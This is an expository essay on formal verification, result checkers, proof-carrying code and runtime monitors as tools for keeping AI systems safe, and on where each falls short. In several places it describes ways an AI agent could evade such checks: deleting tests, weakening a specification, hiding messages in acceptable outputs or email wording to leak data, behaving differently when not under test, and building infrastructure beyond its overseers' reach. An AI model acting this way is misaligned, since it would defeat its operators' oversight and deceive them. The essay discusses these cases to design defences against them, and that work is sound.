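Nobody has formalised "cause no harm" either, though Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that someone had. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, considers the narrower task of proving that a chatbot never produces misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context, so whether a reply is misinformation depends on what its recipient does with it.

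Engineers can sometimes specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of one part. For an automatic brake, they can require that the car keeps a minimum distance from every object, and then work out which of the camera's mistakes would bring it too close. This avoids having to define a pedestrian, but it requires a model of the road.

### Modelling what the system will meet

The main competition covers the verification of networks by themselves. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report on a complementary competition for networks in a closed loop, where the network's output changes its surroundings and the changed surroundings provide its next input. If a network steers a car, for example, the verifier needs equations for the car's motion as well as the network.

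Equations can describe a car fairly well, but deciding what to assume about other drivers is harder. If *E* allows them to do anything, the verifier will find a counterexample in which one of them drives straight into the car, so no design could pass. If *E* allows only lawful driving, the proof won't cover a driver who runs a red light.

The same difficulty arises when software interacts with other software. Suppose an agent sends an ordinary request to another company's database and triggers an unknown bug. To rule this out, *E* would have to describe every program the agent might reach. Proving that the agent's own program is secure against attack is much easier, because the engineer can examine that program.

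Lee, who argues that determinism depends on what a model includes, explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of model. An engineering model specifies how a physical thing should behave. A program is an engineering model of a chip, so if the chip does something else, the chip is faulty. A scientific model describes how a thing does behave, so a model of traffic is wrong if a pedestrian does something it excludes.

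This distinction clarifies Fetzer's objection that no theorem guarantees what a machine will do. Manufacturers can make chips that almost always behave as the program requires, so a proof about the program is usually reliable. A proof that relies on *E* is less reliable because nobody can ensure that pedestrians behave as *E* requires.

Lee gives the example of an accident in San Francisco in October 2023, when a collision threw a pedestrian in front of a self-driving taxi. The taxi braked hard but then pulled out of traffic, which is often sensible, and dragged the person about 20 feet. To prove that this could not happen, the engineers would have had to include a person trapped under the car in their model.

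### Whether certainty prevents learning

Lee goes on to argue that certainty and intelligence may be incompatible. An intelligent system has to learn from what it observes, and he models learning with Bayes' rule:

*P*(*A* | *B*) = *P*(*B* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*)

In his example, *A* means that a pedestrian is under the car, and *B* means that the sensors report that the car hit one. *P*(*A*) is the probability of *A* before the report, and *P*(*A* | *B*) is its probability afterwards.

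Suppose that *P*(*A*) is one in a million. The sensors report a hit 90% of the time if a pedestrian is under the car, and once in 100,000 times otherwise. After a report, the probability of *A* rises to about 8%, which is a good reason to stop and check. But if *P*(*A*) is 0, perhaps because someone has proved that no pedestrian would fit under the car, the right-hand side is 0 whatever the sensors report. Similarly, if *P*(*A*) is 1, it stays at 1, so a system that is certain about *A* either way can never learn that it was wrong.

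Lee calls this the trivial part of his case. More radically, he suggests that prediction is the foundation of intelligence, and that logic and mathematics are products of intelligence. Even a worm with 302 nerve cells predicts the sensations its own movements will cause, so that it can ignore them. Language models learn to do arithmetic by predicting text, and they make mistakes that the chips they run on would not make. Lee concludes that people may never be able to explain such systems by logical deduction.

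If he is right about the origin of intelligence, it may be impossible to derive a useful explanation of a model's replies from its weights. But proving that a chess program makes only legal moves doesn't require explaining why it chooses one move over another.

The argument from Bayes' rule is valid, but it applies only to the proposition that the system is certain about. Suppose a neural network recommends a speed for a delivery robot, and a line of ordinary code sets

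speed = the smaller of the network's recommendation and 5 km/h

Engineers can prove that this program never sets a speed above 5 km/h, whatever the network's weights are. The proof therefore remains valid if they retrain the network every night on the day's deliveries, and the network can still learn to slow down near schools or on ice.

The limit could sometimes make the robot less safe. If the robot is crossing a road and a truck approaches, 8 km/h might be safer than 5, but the robot couldn't act on this even if the network had learned it. So Lee is right that a proved limit can make a system less adaptable, although the system can still learn things that the limit stops it from acting on.

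His example of the pedestrian is different because it involves certainty about the environment. That kind of certainty is dangerous, but verification doesn't require it. A proof shows that Φ holds *if* the assumptions in *E* are true, so

*P*(Φ holds) ≥ *P*(the assumptions are true)

as long as the proof is correct and the machine runs the program properly. If engineers are 95% sure of their assumptions, they should be at least 95% sure of Φ. When they observe something that makes the assumptions less likely, they can reduce that figure, as Bayes' rule requires.

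### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed applying this scheme to advanced AI. A world model (which supplies *E*) describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification (Φ) defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model. The verifier might prove a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out completely.

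Dickson criticises this proposal and an earlier one by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. He starts from the fact that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, according to one analysis. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

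He then asks what it would take to prove that a DNA synthesiser can't produce anything harmful. In his view, the only precise way to predict the effect of a new virus is to simulate it in an entire human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes the proposal as requiring something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

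Even a perfect model would need data about the body's starting state. Dickson notes that a project at Google took years to map about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

These objections are convincing if the aim is to prove that a synthesiser never causes harm. But a commenter on Dickson's post replies that the proposals concern narrower questions, such as whether a synthesiser can make certain known pathogens. For example, the machine could be required to refuse any order containing a 50-letter stretch from the genome of a listed virus. This rule depends only on the text of the order, so proving that the machine's software enforces it requires no biology. But the rule would not stop someone from making a new virus that shares no such stretch with those on the list.

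Dickson also asks how a customer could know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof, with no faulty parts or hidden changes. A customer using a chatbot on the internet can't inspect the machine at all. He expects any guarantee to require continuous physical inspections. This is a serious practical objection to proofs that people are meant to check for themselves, though an operator can inspect its own machines.

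His remaining objection is that AI will not help enough until it is too late. Human experts have spent millions of hours modelling biology and physics, so he doubts that AI systems at the level of human experts would transform the work. He accepts that AI can help with finding proofs, and the verification competition supports this. Researchers at Stony Brook University used an AI coding agent to create a tool called Vibecheck in two months, and it came second out of 13 with no answers rejected in the main part. However, this result is not evidence that AI can supply the missing models of human bodies or societies.

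Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He wrote that people don't need to verify arbitrary software because they can design systems whose safety can be verified. CSER gave a similar answer to the argument from the halting problem. Omohundro added that physics already has a complete theory of everyday phenomena, and that engineers have formal models of materials, fluids and circuits.

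Another commenter objected that engineers rarely derive such models from fundamental physics. Instead, they use measurements and approximations suited to particular situations, and add large margins to cover what the models omit. This seems a fair description of engineering. A proof based on such a model can still be useful, but only under the conditions in which people have tested the model.

Researchers can also design neural networks for verification, with a training method that favours weights that are easy to prove things about. Ladner and colleagues include six image classifiers trained in this way. One labelled 83.5% of small test images correctly, and for 66% of the images a tool could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 would alter the correct label. For a network of the same type trained for changes of up to 8/255, those figures were 57% and 35%. Ordinary networks label well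 over 90% of such images correctly, so designing for verification currently greatly reduces accuracy, even for a modest property.

When pressed, Omohundro said he wants to protect the infrastructure around an advanced AI, which is a more limited aim than proving that the AI itself behaves safely. The infrastructure's software would have no security holes, and its hardware would leak no secrets. Untrusted AI systems could then propose designs along with proofs for trusted programs to check. A critic pointed out that a hostile AI might build its own infrastructure elsewhere, and Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem.

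Some AI security experts now support verification in this limited role. In *AI Security Priorities*, they ranked formal verification of security properties ninth among the ten most important areas for work. The paper proposes developing mechanisms that provably prevent specific dangerous actions, such as copying data out of a system without permission. Dickson's objections about cells and brains don't apply to this aim, because an engineer can define an unauthorised transfer without modelling a human body.

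## Checking results instead of predicting the system that produces them

Omohundro proposed that trusted programs check the work of an untrusted AI system. Because they check only the system's output, nobody has to verify the system itself.

Suppose that a stranger offers to sort lists of numbers. The stranger may use quicksort, a neural network or a roomful of clerks, and may not be honest. A user can run every returned list through a short program:

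```
CHECK(input, output):
    for each pair of neighbours a, b in output:
        if a > b then reject
    for each number in either list:
        if it occurs more often in one list than in the other then reject
    accept
```

Any list that CHECK accepts is in ascending order and contains exactly the numbers in the input, so it meets the specification no matter what produced it. The second test has to count how many times each number appears. If the input is 3, 1, 3, the list 1, 1, 3 is in order, has the right length and contains no new numbers, but it is wrong because it has only one 3.

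McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) warn in *Certifying Algorithms* that the program doing the work could also tamper with the input. If the program can replace the user's list with 1, 2, 3 and then return 1, 2, 3, its output will pass the check. The checker therefore needs its own copy of the original list.

A user who passes on only lists that pass the check will never pass on a wrongly sorted one. This is a safety property, and we can prove it without knowing how the stranger sorts. The check doesn't guarantee liveness, meaning that the user eventually gets a sorted list, because the stranger could take forever or return only incorrect results. A user who must have an answer can set a time limit and then fall back on a verified sorting program.

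### Answers that come with evidence

Some answers are harder to check than a sorted list. Suppose a program receives a list of which wedding guests dislike each other and must work out whether everyone can sit at two tables without seating any such pair together. If the program answers only "no", the hosts can't check this without solving the problem themselves.

A certifying algorithm avoids this by returning a witness along with its answer. The witness is evidence that this particular answer is correct, and a checker examines the input, the answer and the witness together. For the wedding, the witness depends on the answer:

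- If the answer is "yes", the witness is a seating plan. The checker confirms that every guest has a seat and that no hostile pair shares a table.
- If the answer is "no", the witness is a ring containing an odd number of guests, in which each guest and the next dislike each other. Ana and Ben, Ben and Cleo, and Cleo and Ana would be such a ring. Going round it, the guests would have to alternate between the two tables, which is impossible with an odd number.

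Such a ring exists whenever the seating is impossible, but this takes longer to prove, and the hosts don't need to know it. If it were false, the program would sometimes be unable to find a witness, but the checker still wouldn't accept a wrong answer.

Mehlhorn and his colleague Stefan Näher adopted this method after a program in LEDA, their library of algorithms, gave the wrong answer for some networks. The program decides whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines, and they rewrote it to return witnesses. McConnell and colleagues report that the program has about 900 lines of code and its checkers 130. For another LEDA program, the figures are 280 and 26.

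Short checkers are also easier to verify. Rizkallah reports in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* that she and her colleagues had already verified checkers from LEDA with proof tools. The programs that find the answers can then remain unverified, because the checker will reject any wrong answer caused by a bug.

McConnell and colleagues prove that every deterministic program with a formal proof of correctness has a certifying version. Its witness consists of the program's text, the proof and a record of the run. They admit that this is not practical, since people want witnesses mainly when they don't have such a proof.

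### Programs that come with proofs

A proof is more useful as a witness when the thing being delivered is itself a program. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, describes how a computer's owner can safely run a program from a supplier they have no reason to trust:

1. The owner publishes a safety policy. For example, a program may read only the network message it has been given and write only to a small area of memory.
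2. The supplier translates the program into machine instructions and attaches a proof that these instructions obey the policy.
3. The owner's computer derives a logical formula from the instructions. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The computer then checks that the attached proof really proves this formula.
4. If it does, the owner can run the program as often as they like without further checks.

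The rules for deriving the formula are similar to Hoare's. If an instruction reads the memory at address *r* + 8, for instance, the formula includes the condition that the policy allows reading from *r* + 8 whenever the program reaches that point. A supplier can't get a bad program accepted by attaching the proof of a good one, because the owner's computer derives the formula from the program it has received. If someone alters the program on the way, the proof will usually fail, and if it still succeeds, the altered program obeys the policy too.

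Necula tried this with packet filters, small programs that pick out the network messages an application needs. An operating system could run the proved filters directly, and they were ten times faster than equivalent filters in a restricted language, which required the system to check each memory access as the filter ran.

The owner still has to trust the policy, the software that derives the formula and checks the proof, and the hardware, but not the supplier's honesty or methods. Necula writes that a simple version of the proof-checking algorithm needs only a couple of pages of code. Unlike a witness for a single answer, the proof covers every run of the program.

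Finding the proof is much harder than checking it, especially for programs with loops, because someone has to supply the invariants. A supplier can make the proof easier to find by adding tests to the program, for example before each use of an array. Even so, Necula doubted that his way of finding proofs would work for programs of realistic size. He hoped that compilers would eventually produce the proofs as they translated the code.

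### Language models that write proofs

Language models are now another source of proofs, and they suit this arrangement well because a fixed program can check whatever they write. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and tested whether language models could write programs along with proofs that the programs met them. The success rate depended heavily on the language:

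| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier | 3,029 | 82% |
| Rust, with a verifier called Verus | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean, a language for mathematical proofs as well as programs | 7,141 | 27% |

The difference probably arises partly because Dafny's verifier fills in many steps itself, whereas Lean usually needs a more detailed proof. The problems also differed between languages, so the rates can't be compared directly. The rates date from September 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since.

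Bursuc and colleagues also report that success on an easier task, DafnyBench, rose from 68% to 96% in a year. The model receives a finished program and must restore missing hints for the verifier, such as loop invariants. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the 96% counts every problem that at least one of the models solved. The best single model solved about 89%, which is probably the fairer figure to compare with 68%.

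The higher figure is still meaningful because a company could give each problem to all the models and keep any solution the verifier accepts, without knowing in advance which model would succeed. It could also let one model try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success about 94% of the time, since 0.56<sup>5</sup> is about 0.06. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that has failed at a problem is more likely to fail at it again. But if the verifier is sound, failed attempts only waste time.

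The company also has to make sure that the model proves the right thing. Languages of this kind usually let a programmer assume a statement without proving it, so the check must reject any solution that relies on an unapproved assumption. It must also confirm that the model has not changed the specification, since the model could replace "the output is sorted" with "the output is a list", which is much easier to prove.

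Mathematicians can check AI-written theorems in the same way. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unpublished model, many of them with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web, the company said results without such proofs could contain errors. Readers don't have to follow a Lean proof, but they do have to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. If a definition accidentally describes objects that can't exist, every statement about those objects is provable.

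### Whether the process has to be repeatable

*ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) surveys the history of the verification tool ESBMC, whose development Cordeiro leads. The tool searches for a way to make a program break a stated rule within a fixed number of passes through its loops. It can sometimes use induction to extend the result to any number of passes.

Researchers have combined ESBMC with language models to repair faulty programs:

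1. ESBMC finds a violation and records the steps that lead to it.
2. A language model receives the program and this record, and proposes a repair.
3. ESBMC checks the repaired program. If it finds another violation, the model tries again.

This repaired up to 80% of two common kinds of memory error. Models can also generate loop invariants for ESBMC to check. For Hoare's division program, a model might generate *r* < *y* and *x* = *r* + *y* × *q*. ESBMC would reject the first, because it can be false before the loop begins, and use the second. One system that combined a language model with a verifier solved 25 of 47 hard problems from a verification competition, while ESBMC alone solved one.

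Even so, Dantas and colleagues call the unrepeatable output of language models the "most urgent" open problem for such combinations. The same prompt can produce a correct repair on one run and a subtly wrong one on the next, and regulators of safety-critical software may require a repeatable process.

The problem seems less serious where the model only proposes repairs or proofs. The process may succeed on some runs and fail on others, but once the verifier has accepted a program, the developers can save it together with any proof. A regulator can then repeat the check without running the model again. Mathematicians similarly check a proof without asking whoever found it to find it again. If a regulator insists on repeating the search too, developers can use one of the methods for making a model's replies repeatable.

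A subtly wrong repair can still pass if the error is outside what ESBMC checks. The error might appear only after more loop iterations than the tool examined, or the repair might violate a requirement that nobody wrote down. Making the model repeatable wouldn't help catch either kind of error.

Repeatability matters more when the model writes the specification. In a project with the defence company Lockheed Martin, Dantas and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate written requirements for nine control systems into formal statements, which ESBMC then checked. Claude and ESBMC together gave the right verdict for 46.5% of the requirements, about the same as an existing NASA tool, with fewer false alarms. The researchers describe this as an early demonstration that is not ready for use.

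Suppose a requirement reads "the alarm must sound within two seconds if the temperature exceeds 90 degrees". On one run, a model might translate this as "if the temperature exceeds 90, the alarm eventually sounds". A program that sounds the alarm an hour late would then pass. On another run, the model might include the time limit, and the same program would fail. ESBMC could check both statements correctly, but no fixed checker can determine which one matches what the engineers meant.

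Dantas and colleagues recommend that people review model-written specifications before any formal checking begins. This division of work is reasonable because the specification is often much shorter than the proof. Once people have approved the specification, developers can keep it unchanged and let the models' output vary in any way that still satisfies it.

### Fixing the check before the work begins

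Mandl and colleagues apply the same principle to work that nobody can specify completely. They would let an AI agent read code, try out ideas and write drafts inside a bounded region, where its work has no official standing until it passes a fixed "exit check".

Before the agent starts, the company chooses the features that equivalent results must share. Besides test results and changed files, these might include new outside software and security warnings. Mandl and colleagues write π(*y*) for these features of a result *y*. Two results *y* and *y*′ are equivalent if

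π(*y*) = π(*y*′)

The company also chooses a set of conditions *C*, and adopts *y* only if π(*y*) satisfies them.

In their example, an agent has to make a payment program reject invalid international bank account numbers. The conditions include passing old and new tests, using only approved outside software and changing only files in the payments folder. They describe three possible runs:

- In the first, the agent writes the validation code itself and meets every condition.
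- In the second, it uses an unapproved piece of outside software. The code may work, but the exit check rejects it.
- In the third, it writes quite different code that meets every condition and has the same relevant features as the first. The company can adopt either version.

The conditions limit the result but don't fully determine it, so two acceptable results need not be equivalent. For example, if one agent changes two files in the payments folder and another changes three, both results may pass, even though π records the difference.

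If the agent could change the conditions, it could delete a test that it would otherwise fail. The company therefore denies it permission to edit the tests, and the exit check confirms that they are unchanged. However, the checks cover only the conditions that someone included. If the requirement doesn't mention account numbers in lower-case letters, one accepted version may allow them while another rejects them.

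A company might also use a second language model as the exit check. Mandl and colleagues leave open when this would be reliable. Repeated attempts are harmless with a sound verifier, but they become a risk if the verifier sometimes accepts bad results. If the second model wrongly accepts 1% of bad results and the agent submits 100 different bad ones, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%, assuming independent errors.

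Mandl and colleagues haven't tested their scheme in practice. If the exit check works properly, passing it proves that the adopted change satisfies the listed conditions. Passing doesn't prove that the program is correct, because the tests in their example only sample the program's behaviour.

### Results without a cheap check

Some precisely stated questions have answers that are hard to check. If a logical formula has a solution, a program can output it as a witness, and a checker can test it quickly. If the formula has no solution, no known kind of witness is always both short and quick to check, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Programs can produce long proofs instead, and McConnell and colleagues see no reason to exclude these proofs, but checking one may take more time than the user has.

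For many results people want from AI, nobody can say exactly what a checker should look for. Suppose a city asks an AI system for a transport plan. A program can confirm that the plan stays within budget and that the buses can keep to the timetable, but not that the plan will reduce traffic over the next 20 years, because that depends on where people choose to live and work. The city could wait to see whether traffic falls, but it would have to build the roads first.

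Mandl and colleagues therefore suggest different treatment depending on whether people can check a result and whether they can undo it:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Can be undone | Accept automatically if the check succeeds | Accept, then check samples or review later |
| Cannot be undone | Check strictly before anything happens | Require human approval, or don't use a language model |

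Human approval helps only if the person can judge the result. Someone from the eleventh century could approve a sketch of an air conditioner without being able to tell whether it would work. The transport plan is easier to judge because experts know something about traffic, but even they may disagree about it or miss a flaw.

### What the output doesn't reveal

A correct output can also contain a hidden message. Suppose the stranger sorts customer records by surname, and the specification allows customers with the same surname to appear in any order. For each pair of customers who share a surname, the stranger can choose which comes first. With 20 such pairs, there are 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, acceptable lists, and an accomplice who sees the list could read the choice as a message. The user can prevent this by requiring customers with the same surname to stay in their original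 order, which leaves only one acceptable list.

The user can learn even less from the output about what else the stranger did while working. The stranger could sort the records correctly and also email a copy to a competitor. CHECK would still accept the list, because it examines only the input and the output. Proof-carrying code can rule out such an email, since its policy can limit every operation the program performs. But this requires a proof about the program itself, and nobody has one for a large language model that chooses its own actions. If an agent built on such a model can send email, the user has to block the message before it is sent, because rejecting the list afterwards won't undo the leak.

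## Limiting actions while the system runs

A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches a system as it runs and blocks or replaces actions that would break a rule. The user needs one to block an email before an agent sends it. Engineers already use monitors around components and people whose behavior they can't predict.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 fighter. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A monitor called Auto GCAS detected that it was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Nobody can verify a pilot, but the designers of Auto GCAS needed to know only where the ground was and how the aircraft would respond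 to the recovery manoeuvre.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

The Simplex architecture applies this idea to software. It has three parts:

- a high-performance controller that nobody has verified
- a simpler, verified controller that can keep the system safe
- a verified decision module that chooses which of them is in control

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) compares this to keeping a slow, verified sorting program in reserve in case a fast, unverified one is late or fails its check. A command to a vehicle is harder to check than a sorted list, because nobody may know which command is correct. Sha proposes that the decision module allow any command that leaves the simple controller able to keep the system safe, whether or not that command is the correct one.

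His real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses the simpler control laws of the older Boeing 747, which engineers understand well after more than 25 years of use. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within conditions the secondary one can handle.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls such conditions recoverable states. From a recoverable state, the simple controller can keep the system in recoverable states forever. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but is not in a recoverable state.

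### When the switch has to act

Suppose that a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. The distance it needs to stop is

*v*² / 2*a* = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m

The decision module checks the gap every 0.1 seconds, and the vehicle covers 2 m in that time. The module must therefore switch to the braking controller before the gap falls below 42 m. If it let the vehicle continue when the gap was 41 m, the gap would be 39 m at the next check, and the vehicle would hit the obstacle at about 3 m/s even with full braking.

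This assumes that the unverified controller keeps the speed constant between checks. If it can accelerate the vehicle at 3 m/s², the speed could reach 20.3 m/s by the next check. The vehicle would then need 41.2 m to stop, so the module has to act at about 43.2 m.

The proof that the vehicle never hits the obstacle is by induction on the number of checks:

1. At the start, the vehicle has enough room to stop.
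2. If the module lets the unverified controller continue, the vehicle will still have enough room at the next check, whatever that controller does in between.
3. If the module switches to braking, the vehicle stops in time.

The unverified controller could be a neural network, a person or a random number generator, because the proof uses only a limit on how far and how fast the vehicle can go between checks. Hobbs and colleagues point out that such a proof gets no harder as the unverified controller becomes more complex. Engineers also don't have to repeat the proof when they change that controller.

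The proof relies on the brakes performing as assumed. If a wet road reduces braking to 3 m/s², a vehicle that starts braking 42 m from the obstacle will hit it at about 12 m/s. Designers can assume the worst road conditions they expect, but the vehicle will then brake earlier than necessary on dry roads. The monitor also has to keep working. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle, so a crash in the operating system beneath them could invalidate the guarantee.

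Most systems have no formula as simple as the one for stopping distance. Engineers can calculate a set of recoverable states in advance, but for complicated systems this may be infeasible, or the set may leave out many safe states. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the recovery manoeuvre from the current state, as Auto GCAS does when it compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. These predictions become less accurate further into the future. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that engineers' ability to describe the recoverable states still limits the design of safe switching.

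### The cost of intervening too often

To avoid needless interventions, the designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot said that a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, leaving them with no protection.

To find out when an intervention would seem justified, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers counted a recovery as a nuisance if it began 1.5 seconds or more before the last possible moment.

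If the decision module hands back control as soon as the danger has passed, the unverified controller may immediately recreate the danger, and the system will keep switching between the two controllers. Designers can prevent this by requiring the simple controller to finish its manoeuvre first. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the module returns control to the high-performance controller, which may be learned, when the system is safe and stable again.

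### Shields for systems that learn

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A shield is a monitor that filters the program's actions, often both during and after training. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a shield that is separate from the learning process, so it works with any learning algorithm.

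*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent had to cross a slippery grid to reach a goal without sliding into lava. A shield used a model of the grid to calculate the risk of every move from every position. The researchers trained one agent with a risk threshold of 1%, one with 0.1%, and one without a shield. Both shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

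The thresholds help to explain why a few accidents still happened. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of ending in lava on each move, it has about a 10% chance of at least one accident in 100 moves. A limit on the risk of each move is therefore much weaker than the same limit on a whole run.

In a second test, the agent had to avoid an adversary, and the researchers set the threshold to zero. They had the shield allow only moves that would be safe whatever the adversary did, rather than trying to predict its behavior.

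A shield can be safe but not very useful. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) tested one on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The robot had a perfect safety record and earned the maximum reward of 1,000 for staying healthy, but the shield intervened at every step, so the learned controller never controlled the robot. The paper attributes this kind of result to the quality of the backup controller and the small range of states in which the researchers could verify it.

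Shields have a clear advantage over tests because they work during real use. With an accurate model of the grid, a shield would stop Santos-Grueiro's conditional agent from taking the risky shortcut, whether or not the agent classified its situation as a test.

### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) works out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only halt a program. In one of his examples, a program must not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor halts it when it is about to send a message.

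No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever break this rule, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. The monitor avoids this limit because it only has to detect the forbidden step when the program is about to take it, rather than predict it.

But the monitor has less information than a verifier, which can analyze every possible execution from the program's text. The monitor observes only one execution, up to the current step. It therefore can't enforce a rule that compares executions, such as the rule that a displayed digit must not depend on the user's PIN. It also has to decide after a finite number of steps, without information about what the program would do next. Schneider proves that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

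For example, suppose a seller's program must eventually deliver whatever a customer has paid for. This requirement includes a liveness property. A monitor can stop the program from doing anything other than delivering once the customer has paid, but it can't make the program deliver, and halting the program wouldn't help the customer.

The monitor also can't enforce some safety properties by halting the program. For example, "No user waits more than ten seconds for access" is a safety property because a violation occurs at a definite time, but halting the program doesn't stop the clock. Halting works if the limit is ten steps of the program instead of ten seconds.

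*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Consider a rule that nobody may log in for three minutes after a failed login. The monitor can't prevent the failure or stop the clock, but it can enforce the rule by refusing logins until the three minutes are up. It can't enforce a rule that every request must receive a delivery within three minutes, because that rule is broken when time runs out, and the monitor can't stop the clock.

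### Monitors that change what a program does

A monitor that can hold back actions or add its own can enforce more policies than one that can only stop the program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) gives the example of a program that must eventually carry out an audit if it does anything at all. The monitor holds back the program's actions but lets the program run as if they had taken effect. When the program carries out the audit, the monitor releases them all.

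This rule is a liveness property, so the monitor enforces something Schneider's can't. But the monitor doesn't make the program carry out the audit. If the audit never happens, the program's actions never take effect, which Ligatti and colleagues count as obeying the rule.

The method also requires the monitor to simulate an action while holding it back. This isn't always possible. For example, a monitor can't wait for the reply to an email before determining whether to send the email. The monitor may also never reach a point where it can release the actions it has held back. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens, but always opens the next file before closing the previous one. At least one file is always open, so there is never a point at which the program has met all its obligations.

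The braking controller is an example of a monitor adding an action. Adding an action can also help meet deadlines. If a delivery is due within three minutes and a verified backup can make it in one, the monitor can hand the job to the backup after two.

### Which harms a monitor can prevent

A monitor can prevent a harmful event only if its designers can define the event precisely and the monitor can detect it approaching and act in time. A collision with a stationary obstacle meets these conditions. The designers can define it as a gap of zero between the vehicle and the obstacle, sensors can measure the gap, and the brakes can stop the vehicle if applied early enough.

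Leaks of customer records are harder to prevent. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways of sending a message, some of them deep inside the system, and a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified all of these ways. An agent could also disguise the records, for example by encoding them in the wording of an ordinary email. A stricter rule against sending anything after reading the records would stop this, but it would also block harmless emails.

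Harm through persuasion is even harder to prevent. Suppose a chatbot talks someone into a bad investment. A monitor can check each reply and block it before the person sees it, but whether the reply is harmful depends on the person's finances, what else they have read and what the market does next year. A monitor could enforce a rule against recommending any particular investment if someone defined "recommend" precisely enough for a program to check. The rule would also block good advice, and the chatbot could still persuade people to do other foolish things. Designers could use a second language model to judge the replies, but they would have an estimated error rate instead of a proof.

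Code written by an agent may cause harm long after the agent has finished, on an unmonitored computer. To prevent this, the agent's monitor would have to judge from the code's text whether the code will ever do something harmful, which is the problem verifiers face. Where the specification is precise enough, it would be better to require the agent to prove that the code meets it. If the operator instead runs the code in the same monitored environment as the agent, the monitor can, without analysing the code, block any forbidden action it attempts.

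An agent may also have no safe state to return to. A car can stop at the roadside, and a plane can circle. But if an agent is moving a database and has deleted some records before copying them, halting it would leave those records lost. Its designers could require it to finish and check the copy before deleting anything, so that the monitor could halt it at any point without losing data.

### What certifiers ask for

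Certifiers have already had to handle components that nobody can fully verify. Sha gives the example of an autopilot certified to Level A, the highest level under DO-178B, which was then the standard for aircraft software. The autopilot takes commands from a guidance system so complex that it can achieve only Level C. The flight control system as a whole must still meet Level A, so its designers have to show that it stays safe whatever commands the guidance system sends. Sha adds that engineers were solving such problems case by case, without a general method.

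DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011, requires developers to show that software meets its stated requirements, with more demanding evidence at higher levels. They must test the software against those requirements, trace the code back to them, and measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. A supplement, DO-333, allows formal proofs to replace some tests. Developers don't have to predict every action the software will take in service.

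However, this process suits trained networks poorly because engineers cannot trace a network's weights to specific requirements the way they can trace lines of ordinary code. This obstacle would remain even if the network's outputs were easy to predict.

Under ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, engineers start from hazards and set safety goals, such as preventing unintended acceleration. They grade each goal from A to D according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could control it. They may divide a grade D requirement between a component developed to ordinary quality standards and a sufficiently independent one that meets grade D. This allows them to put a strictly developed monitor around a less strictly developed controller, as in Simplex.

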